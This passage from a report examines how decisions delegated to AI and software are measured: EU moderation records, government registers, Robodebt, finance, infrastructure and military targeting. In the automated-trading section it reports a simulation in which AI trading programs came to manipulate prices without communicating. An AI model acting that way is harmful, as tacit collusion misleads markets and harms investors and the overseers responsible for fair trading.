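The 16% covers very different kinds of delegation. About 10% of respondents had used an agent to buy products, 11% had let AI refill a shopping cart and pay, 11% had let it carry out banking tasks, and 9% had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi. Self-driving taxis operate in only a few of the 23 markets, so some people probably counted driver-assistance features. If these four uses make up the whole 16%, people in that group had tried two or three of them on average. Delegation may therefore be concentrated among enthusiasts, or some respondents may have interpreted the questions broadly. EY's report summarises the questions without giving their wording, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

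EY matched its sample in each market to that market's population by age, gender and location, but weighted every market equally, so Ireland counts as much as India. The 16% is therefore an average across markets, not the share of their combined population that delegates to AI. EY also advises companies on AI, and in its report it tells business leaders that the shift to autonomous AI is "too big for companies to ignore".

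Among the same respondents, 36% would prefer AI to apply discounts automatically at the checkout, but only 21% were open to having it book doctor's appointments. Seven in ten agreed that human oversight remains essential.

A survey of people who build agents comes closer to measuring what AI is allowed to do. According to Stein, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Melissa Pan and colleagues, surveyed 306 practitioners and found that 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Neither the Census Bureau nor McKinsey measures such limits on authority. However, limiting how long an agent can run doesn't limit how much is at stake, since an agent can send a payment in one step.

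## Official records of automated decisions in government and on online platforms

Survey respondents may not know how much their organisation lets software decide. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides more direct evidence by requiring online platforms to file a record of each decision to restrict a user's content or account, and to state how much of the decision was automated. Several governments also publish lists of the automated systems they use.

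### One record per moderation decision

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a "statement of reasons". It also sends a copy, without personal data, to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which has been open to the public since September 2023. According to the database's home page, 367 platforms submitted 3.8 billion statements in the latest 180 days, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

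The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out what each record contains. The main fields are:

| Field | What the platform enters |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removing, disabling, demoting or labelling content, stopping payments, or suspending a service or account |
| Ground | Illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms, with an explanation |
| Facts | Free text on the circumstances of the decision |
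| Category and content type | For example, a scam or hate speech, in a video or a text |
| Territory and dates | Countries affected, date of posting and start of the restriction |
| Source | A notice from outside, or the platform's own initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not automated |

Platforms must fill in both automation fields. The detection field is unusual because it captures a little of what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. If software finds the suspicious posts and a moderator decides each case, the moderator makes every recorded decision but sees only the posts the software selected.

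The database omits decisions to leave content up. Suppose a filter screens 10,000 posts, removes 90 and sends 100 doubtful ones to moderators, who remove 60. The platform files 150 statements, one for each removal, and reports 60% of the removals as fully automated. But software alone decided whether 9,900 of the posts stayed up, or 99%. The database also has no field for the kind of software used, so a list of banned words counts the same as a modern AI model.

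Even so, the database is the closest public equivalent to a delegation rate counted decision by decision. Anthropic's sample of about a million tool calls also has a record for each item, but Anthropic holds the data, and the record of whether a person was involved is a model's guess. In the DSA database, the platform that made the decision reports whether a person was involved, and anyone can download the data. The platforms' transparency reports, which the DSA also requires, give only totals.

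### Shares by platform

The overall figure of 43% is not very informative about social media. According to Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, nearly all of them about product listings. His estimate of the monthly volume is about three times what the official total implies, so the exact proportion is uncertain. But one dominant platform can easily distort a pooled share, as Claude Code probably did in Anthropic's figures for business use.

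For social media, the best recent figures come from Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. They analysed all 630 million statements that the eight largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' own reports. These are the clearest cases:

| Platform | Statements | Automation in the database | Automation in the platform's own reports |
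|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Broadly similar |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated | Very high share solely automated |
| Facebook | 184 million | None fully automated | Extensive |
| Instagram | 53 million | None fully automated | Extensive |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost none | Some, in earlier reports |

LinkedIn and YouTube also report much more automation in their own reports than in the database. The entry for X's own reports comes from *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), which found the same contradiction at Facebook and Instagram.

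The platforms appear to draw the line between "fully" and "partially" automated decisions in different places, and Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission for clearer definitions. If a moderator removes one image and software then removes 10,000 copies of it, that could count as one human decision carried out 10,000 times, 10,000 automated decisions, or 10,000 partially automated ones. Relabelling Pinterest's partially automated decisions as fully automated would raise the fully automated share across all eight platforms by about 27 percentage points, without any change in moderation.

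TikTok's figures look the most consistent, but they may measure different things. Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes latest EU usage, enforcement data* (2026) reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, which is close to the 91% in the database. However, Trujillo and colleagues list 93.8% as TikTok's recall, the share of violating content that its automated systems catch. A system could catch nearly all violating content and still leave many of the decisions to people, so the two percentages may be close by coincidence.

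### How far to trust the records

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) audited all 353 million records that the same eight platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. It found that the platforms only partly followed the database's structure and that the structure didn't fully suit their needs. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the checks on 1.58 billion records from 2024 and found that the early problems remained.

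Many decisions also seem to be missing from the database. YouTube reports 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms in the second half of 2025, excluding advertisements, while the database has 0.17 million. For the same kind of action, TikTok reports 259 million, and the database has 169 million. X reports 21 million, but the database has none of them because X files statements only about illegal content. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data whether such gaps come from errors, different ways of counting or different readings of the law. They also can't see actions that a platform leaves out of both its reports and the database.

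In practically all its statements, X reports that it made the decision without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. The Commission's software rejects a statement if the platform leaves the automation field blank or enters "maybe", but it can't check whether "not automated" is true.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) makes this point more generally by separating a record's conformance to a format, which software can check, from its fidelity to what happened, which requires evidence from outside the record. The paper also lists ten questions that a record of a decision should answer. The DSA format fully answers four and partly answers two. It leaves out the other four: why the matter was open to dispute, what the outcome depends on, whether anyone could work out the outcome again from the record, and how to challenge it.

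Platforms could cover these four points in the free text, but Brandes found that only 2 of 25 real statements addressed any of them. In 18, the text didn't explain why the content broke the rule. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether a "partially automated" decision involved a person who understood the case. The sample is tiny, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding.

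The study of 2024 is a rough test of how sensitive the records are. Tessa and colleagues expected platforms to adjust their moderation around the European Parliament elections, but found no meaningful change in the eight months they examined. Either the platforms did not change their moderation or the database was too coarse to show the changes. Similarly, a delegation statistic may stay flat because delegation has not changed or because the data are too coarse to show that it has.

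The database provides data much faster than an annual survey, though it falls well short of its aim of working in almost real time. In late 2025, X took a median of 31 days to submit a statement and TikTok took nearly 18. The automation fields also kept the same options when a July 2025 format revision changed many of the content categories.

Users can contest a restriction, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. If platforms had filed statements at the recent rate throughout, the reversals would equal about 0.3% of those statements. This is a poor estimate of the error rate, because many people never complain and a seller may not care about one delisted product. The reversals show that people can undo individual decisions, but the database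 has no information on whether a platform could moderate without its software.

### Registers of government systems

Public registers list systems rather than individual decisions. The US federal inventory is the largest of those discussed here. Each agency reports its "use cases", meaning particular applications of AI, to the Office of Management and Budget. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the April 2026 edition lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, and that agencies have deployed or piloted 1,818 of them.

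Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the previous year's total as 1,757, which means the number more than doubled. But ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives 2,133, which would make the increase about 69%. FedScoop reports that NASA went to 425 use cases, a rise of roughly 2,260%, which implies that it started with about 18. On the lower of the two baselines, NASA alone contributed more than a fifth of the total increase. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably reflected both better reporting and more use, as well as NASA's contribution.

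The inventory's "high-impact" category comes closest to measuring authority. OMB applies it to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies were required to put minimum safeguards in place for these systems by April 2026. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that parts of the Department of Justice had not finished the required assessments. FedScoop found large differences in how readily agencies disclose high-impact uses, so an agency with few entries may just apply the label more narrowly.

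The inventory omits some of the most important uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It also lets other agencies certify that they use common commercial products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. The inventory might therefore not show that an official takes policy advice from an ordinary chatbot.

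The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for more detail on fewer systems. It applies to "algorithmic tools", which the UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines broadly enough to include complex software that isn't AI. Each record has a summary for the public and a more technical part for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The technical part covers how often staff use the tool and what they review, which would help an analyst estimate delegation if departments gave comparable numbers.

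*UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives 125 as its latest count of records published by the UK government. By the end of 2025, the government had met its commitment to publish records for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March of that year. The commitment did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, and any tool that nobody identified would also be missing from the records.

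The Dutch Algorithm Register, which opened in December 2022, takes entries from municipalities and other public bodies. Entries describe an algorithm's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses and the role people play in the outcome.

None of these registers can be used to calculate the share of decisions that software makes, because they list systems without counting each system's decisions. A chatbot that answers ten questions a week gets one entry, and so does a system that rules on a million benefit claims. If an agency retired two small chatbots and launched the benefits system, its total would fall by one even though it had delegated far more decisions to software. To calculate the share, an analyst would need the number of decisions each system makes, the number staff make without it, and information on how much staff rely on its output.

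### Where the law draws the line

Lawyers have had to decide how much reliance on software makes a decision automated. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome.

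The word "solely" seemed to let a lender avoid the rule by buying an automated credit score, having an employee sign the refusal, and claiming that a person had decided. The EU Court of Justice considered this arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

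The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. It reasoned that applicants would otherwise lose protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would not officially have made a decision.

This brings the law closer to real authority than to formal authority. If the lending office described earlier counted signatures, it would report no automated decisions, because its officers sign all 1,000 decisions a year. Under the SCHUFA test, many of its refusals could count as automated because they are based on a score. OMB's phrase "principal basis" works similarly.

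Both tests are hard to turn into a number. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. But officers who studied every file might have refused the same people, so this agreement is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Article 22 defines automated decisions and gives individuals protection against them, but the GDPR does not require companies to publish how many such decisions they make.

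### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme can be used to test what a delegation rate would have revealed, because the government automated a consequential decision on a large scale and a royal commission later investigated it. The scheme used simple software whose central calculation was a division by 26. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who says it was "not technically an AI system".

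The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had earned too much to qualify for them. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had a yearly figure. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, says the department's system divided the yearly income by 26, compared the result with what the person had reported, and automatically raised a debt if the two didn't match.

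For example, someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and correctly report no income for the other half. They would earn A$13,000 that year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would record A$500 of undeclared income for each fortnight in which they had earned nothing. The method works only for people whose income is steady, and many people on welfare have irregular work.

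Software therefore made the comparison, did the calculation and raised the debt. People designed, approved and continued the scheme. By late 2016, the scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Information Age puts the number of people who received notices at 526,000. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* puts it at 453,000 people, from whom the government claimed A$1.7 billion.

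The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme condemned Robodebt in its *Report* (2023). In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, his statement as prime minister, Albanese quotes its finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and made many people feel like criminals. Some took out loans or drew on their retirement savings to pay debts they didn't owe, and media reports linked several suicides to the scheme. The Greens cite the commission's estimate that Robodebt cost the government a net A$565 million, though it was initially projected to save A$1.5 billion.

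If the department had published a delegation rate, the share of welfare debts that software raised without a person checking the case, the expansion would have appeared as a steep rise in the second half of 2016. The weekly count would have shown how many people were exposed. A register entry would have been the same whether the department sent 20 notices a week or 20,000.

But the automation rate wouldn't have shown that the debts were wrong, because a lawful system that used accurate fortnightly payslips could have had the same rate. To tell the two systems apart, someone would have had to recalculate a sample of debts from the original pay records or check whether the law allowed averaging. The department could also have described its decisions as partially automated, since recipients could respond to a notice and staff dealt with some of the replies.

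APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, and the government scrapped it in May 2020. Information Age reports that the method was known to be illegal. The people in charge caused the three-year delay, since they had been warned and could have stopped the software much sooner.

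Welfare recipients lost influence over decisions about their own lives to the officials and ministers who used the software, not to the software itself. A delegation rate would have reflected this loss without showing who gained power. The reversal depended on people outside the department who could still act. Journalists reported the cases, judges ruled on the law, and recipients brought a class action that ended in a settlement. They could also check the reasoning, because anyone with a set of payslips can see what is wrong with dividing annual income by 26. A debt calculated by a large AI model from hundreds of factors would be harder to check.

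The Robodebt commission's 57 recommendations included a body to monitor automated decisions in government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements on how they use AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or contained little useful information.

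## Delegation in finance, critical infrastructure and the military

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a record of each moderation decision. Financial regulators learn how firms use AI mostly by surveying them, although a failed payment system can do far more damage than a wrongly removed post.

### How far UK financial firms let agents act

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), two of the UK's financial regulators, published their fourth survey of AI in October 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covers 196 firms, of which 105 answered the full set of questions, including those on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the shares of these 105 firms that use agents at each level of autonomy:

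| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. The last row represents about two firms, so one more would have raised it to 3%. Firms were especially cautious about agents that execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. No more than 9% expected to use agents for any of these within a year, even counting deployments still being planned.

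"Predefined rules" can cover very different amounts of authority. The 46% would include both a bank that lets an agent refund charges of up to £20 and one that lets an agent move investments worth £20 million as long as it stays within a risk limit.

The survey also gives each firm the same weight, although AI use is concentrated. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the top ten respondents had 43% of all AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. Autonomous agents at two small investment advisers would matter much less than autonomous agents at two of these ten firms.

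Questions about agents can also miss older forms of automation, such as credit-scoring models that automatically reject loan applicants. These models use AI, but they aren't agents in the usual sense. A bank that uses one to reject thousands of customers could therefore truthfully answer that no agent approves outcomes for them.

The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that about 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms rather than of uses, so comparing the two doesn't show whether anything changed in two years.

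If 100 firms each have 50 uses of AI, and one use at each firm is fully autonomous, then 2% of uses are autonomous but 100% of firms have an autonomous use. If only two of the firms had an autonomous use, the shares would be 0.04% of uses and 2% of firms. The unchanged figure therefore doesn't show whether firms delegated more or less in 2026 than in 2024. The respondents also changed. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 118 firms took part in the 2024 survey, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the 2026 results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

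In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms surveyed, compared with the Bank's 2%. Much of the gap could come from what counts as autonomy. If acting within predefined rules counts, the Bank's figure is at least 46%. Differences between the samples may explain some of the remaining gap.

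JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*. This policy rules out one form of delegation, but it doesn't show how often the firms' traders depart from what an AI system recommends.

### What financial authorities count

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked them how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), found that most respondents collected some data on adoption, usually through surveys. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it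 more often.

The UK survey has recently come out every two years. In the earlier example of lending decisions, the faster curve could rise from 8.3% to 50% between one survey and the next.

Authorities also lack common definitions, even for seemingly simple facts such as who developed a model. Some banks that buy a model and modify it call the result a third-party model, while others call it internally developed. Two banks with the same system could therefore report different levels of dependence on suppliers.

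The Financial Stability Board distinguishes between direct indicators, which measure a vulnerability itself, and proxy indicators, which offer indirect evidence of it. Patents can be a misleading proxy for AI adoption. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications over ten years. AI's share of their applications grew for most of the decade, then levelled off in the last three years. Generative AI spread quickly during those three years, and the US Census Bureau's business survey recorded a sharp rise in AI use among lenders in 2025. Banks don't need to patent AI they buy from a supplier, so a regulator who relied on patents might have concluded that AI's spread was slowing.

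The Census Bureau's survey is one of the most frequently updated sources, with new results every two weeks, but it covers the largest financial institutions unevenly. Job advertisements and company reports are also easy to collect, but they are just as vague as the survey about what AI is allowed to decide.

Authorities also struggle to assess how critical a system is, because this requires knowing what would happen to a bank's operations without it. The Financial Stability Board doubts that surveys are enough to assess this. For suppliers of generative AI, it suggests indicators of how critical the service is, how concentrated the market is, how easily a firm could switch to another supplier and how much the financial system as a whole relies on the supplier. These indicators are a better measure of vulnerability than the number of AI users.

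Many regulators also prefer "technology-neutral" rules, which apply to a bank's systems whether or not they use AI. If banks report every serious computer failure in the same way, the regulator may be unable to tell which failures involved AI. The FCA plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. Near-misses could be useful early evidence because they can expose a weak safeguard before anyone loses money.

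### Automated trading

Trading firms delegated decisions to software long before they had AI agents. In algorithmic trading, a program decides when to buy or sell, at what price or in what quantity. In high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, firms place and cancel orders within fractions of a second.

Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market depend heavily on how it is defined. In a 2014 study of a sample of European shares, the European Securities and Markets Authority attributed 24% of the value traded to high-frequency trading when it counted only firms that mainly did this kind of trading, and 43% when it looked for orders that traders changed or cancelled very quickly. Neither method separates programs that follow fixed rules from those that learn from data.

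That difference matters for human control because a supervisor can read a rule such as "sell if the price falls by 2%", which a programmer decided in advance, while a learning system may arrive at a strategy that nobody wrote or intended. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs traded with one another. By repeatedly responding to each other's moves, the programs could gradually come to manipulate prices without communicating.

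### The flash crash

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 shows what can happen when software does much of the trading. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell hundreds of points within minutes, to about 9% below its previous close, and then recovered most of the loss. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the crash in a joint staff report published that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

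Investors were already nervous when a large investor started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The investor used a program set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

The program followed a simple, fixed rule. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 900. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume. If this tripled the volume to 30,000, the target would rise to 2,700, even though no additional long-term buyers had arrived.

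In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume. Their combined holdings grew by only about 200, because they were mostly passing the same contracts around. Their share of transactions therefore overstates their influence on the market, since the investor's earlier decision to sell $4.1 billion regardless of price was far more important.

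A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops trading when prices are about to move too far, then paused the E-Mini market for five seconds. The pause was too short for people to meet and decide what to do, but it was enough to break the cycle of automatic responses. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

Individual shares had no comparable circuit breaker, and many collapsed after the futures market had started to recover. Some traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% above or below the shares' earlier level. US regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares the following month.

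The crash also shows why an off switch at each firm may not be enough. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. The pauses returned control to people, as designed, but they also removed many buyers and sellers from the market at once, which made prices even more erratic. Although each firm could manage without its software for a few minutes, the market had come to depend on enough firms keeping theirs running.

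In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said she expects the financial system to become more autonomous, with agents devising and executing trading strategies. At the time, investors mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to the Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. Breeden is concerned that agents might all respond to the same trigger in the same way. The Bank is studying this with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, including whether regulators need circuit breakers or "kill switches" that could stop trading across a whole market.

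### Payments and deposits

Stopping a stock market for five seconds does little harm, but stopping payments is more serious because people need to buy food and employers need to pay wages.

Most evidence on payments by AI agents concerns experiments and potential customers. Legal 500 reports that applications to the FCA's AI testing programmes rose by roughly 50% in a year and included several pilots of payments by agents. The FCA found that 16% of UK consumers use AI to support their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain and compare information. These uses involve adoption but little delegation, although EY's international survey found that 11% of people had let AI carry out banking tasks. In *The Mills Review*, which he chaired for the FCA, Sheldon Mills expects consumer financial services to become "AI-enabled, continuous and delegated" by 2030 and beyond.

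Banks can calculate agents' share of payments only if they know which payments agents started. An agent that uses a customer's ordinary login may look just like the customer. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is working on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority. If the framework required agents to identify themselves with each payment, banks could add up the number and value of agent payments.

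AI agents that manage only a small share of deposits could still be dangerous if many of them act together. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, warned that agents might withdraw deposits faster than banks can respond. Suppose a bank can pay out 10% of its deposits in a day, and agents manage 15% of them. If the agents are all copies of one model that rates the bank as unsafe, they all withdraw and the bank runs out of cash within minutes, even though people still manage 85% of the deposits. If the agents use different models and only a third of them withdraw, the bank loses 5% of its deposits, which it can pay.

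Any single depositor could switch off their agent at no cost. That would not help a bank whose deposits had already gone.

### Whether a bank could manage without AI

A bank can keep every important decision with people and still be unable to operate without AI, for instance if its traders rely on an AI system to calculate their risks. The UK survey has more evidence on dependence on suppliers than on this wider dependence on AI.

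Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026 and 53% of the highly material ones. The share of highly material systems from outside suppliers was 35% in 2024, according to DIGIT. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest providers of cloud services and computing power accounted for 79% of the reported relationships for those services, and the three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships for model access. Firms described many of their cloud providers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving them.

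Firms also understand third-party systems less well than their own. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding to oversee systems they had developed, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurances. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, a bank that can't investigate what its supplier's system does has little real authority over the results, even if the contract gives it the right to object.

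Vendors can also change a system while the bank is using it. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum run by the Bank of England, record members' concern that vendors often update products at short notice and leave firms little control over the changes. A bank might test a system thoroughly in March and be using a different version in April, without anyone at the bank having decided to delegate more.

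Many financial firms also use the same few models. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. Among regulators, 48% used OpenAI's. If a regulator checks a bank's work with the model the bank used to produce it, both may make the same mistake. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that shared technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected. It adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

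A bank's exit plan usually describes how to change AI suppliers. This protects the bank if a supplier fails or raises its prices, but AI still does the work. A plan for doing the work without AI is much more demanding.

A bank might use AI to check a million card payments a day for fraud. Without it, 50 employees who can each check 200 payments a day by hand could cover 10,000, or 1% of the total. An older rule-based program might handle the rest, though it would miss more fraud. The bank could then truthfully report that it has a tested fallback. To judge the fallback, a regulator would need to know how much of the normal work it can do, how well, and for how long.

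The FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems and maintain fallback options, according to The Paypers. If firms had to report the test results, regulators would learn much more about how dependent firms are on AI than they do from the number of systems in use.

### Control of essential services

Power stations, waterworks, telephone networks and railways run on operational technology, the computers and equipment that monitor and control physical processes. AI can do quite different jobs there. At a waterworks, for example, it might:

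- forecast how much water the town will need tomorrow
- predict which pump is likely to break down
- recommend pump settings for an operator to approve
- change the settings itself

A water utility manager who answers yes to "do you use AI?" could mean that AI predicts maintenance needs, provides forecasts to pump operators, or runs the pumps itself. Only the last clearly gives the system control of the water supply. Forecasts may still influence the supply if operators always set the pumps by them, while maintenance predictions affect it only indirectly.

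Ordinary automation makes a simple delegation rate even harder to interpret. When a fault sends too much current through a power line, a protective relay disconnects it in a fraction of a second. No person could react in time, so people have long delegated nearly all of these decisions to equipment. As with the autopilot, they lose little influence by doing so, because engineers chose the relay's limit, can test the relay and can change the limit. If a grid operator replaced the fixed limit with a learning system that set its own, the automated share of disconnections would stay close to 100%, but people would control less of what happened.

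In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance advises operators to consider carefully whether AI suits a task, to keep people involved and to build in failsafes. It sets out good practice, so it can't be used to measure how many plants have AI controlling equipment or how many people those plants serve.

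A useful count would weight each system by what depends on it. Suppose AI controls the pumps at 10 of a country's 100 waterworks. Those ten are only 10% of the waterworks, but they could supply 60% of the population if they serve the largest cities. If staff at all ten can run the pumps by hand, the country is less vulnerable than one with five AI-run waterworks that nobody can operate manually.

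A December 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity network, which did not involve AI, shows how much manual operation can matter. Hackers took over the control systems of three regional power companies and opened circuit breakers at their substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the software the companies would have used to turn it back on. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours, though the control systems took far longer to repair.

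The companies recovered quickly because they still had manual switches and crews who knew how to use them. A network with the same share of remotely controlled substations could have taken much longer to recover if it had removed both to save money. Manual operation can also keep a system running only temporarily and at a lower standard. Crews can staff substations for a few weeks, but a company that has halved its workforce may be unable to do so for a year.

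### Military decision support

Armed forces use AI decision-support systems to analyse intelligence, suggest targets and rank possible courses of action. A person then decides whether to attack. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that US policy neglects these systems because people assume they preserve human judgement.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that recommend targets to a commander. A count of fully autonomous attacks based on the directive could therefore be zero even in a war in which AI had proposed every target.

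Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how such a system might work. Analysts use it to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level for each target and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and requests ways to strike it. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the system generates a revised plan that uses a weapon with a larger blast radius. Officers and a military lawyer then weigh the chance that the target will escape against the greater risk to civilians.

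The officers make a real choice at that point, but the system has agenda control because it has already selected and ranked the places on the list and selected the plans to offer. It also supplies the civilian harm estimate that the officers use to judge its plan. Suppose it scans 10,000 buildings and lists 50, and the officers reject 10. Their records would show a 20% override rate, which looks like careful supervision. The records would not cover the 9,950 buildings that the officers never considered, some of which may have been better targets.

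Public information on how much militaries delegate to AI is scarce and often disputed. The best-known account concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

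The two accounts differ on who had real authority, although in both a person approved each attack. Review times recorded by the system could help settle the question, but armed forces have strong reasons to keep them secret. Even if the times were released, a 20-second review might have followed an hour of work by another analyst, or it might have been the only time a person examined the target.

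In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the US Army's use of the Maven Smart System, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reports that a targeting team of about 20 people could match the output of one that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the smaller team lost its software and each member worked at the earlier pace, its output would fall by about 99%. The comparison is rough, since other technology has also improved since 2003, but it shows how an army could keep the formal right to decide but be unable to fight at the same speed without AI.

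An army in that position might find it hard to switch off a system it no longer trusted, especially if its enemy kept using one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Maven Smart System reportedly uses Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose commercial model, so an army may share a supplier with banks and government offices.

They recommend that the Department of Defense name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI helps to select targets or recommends lethal force. They also recommend that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage and that the systems keep readable records of their reasoning. Such records could show how many targets came from AI, how long people spent on each and how often they considered targets the AI had not listed. An inspector with access to classified material could check these figures even if the public did not see them. The department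 would still need to run exercises without the software to find out whether its staff could select targets themselves.

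## Whether a person who approves AI decisions still decides

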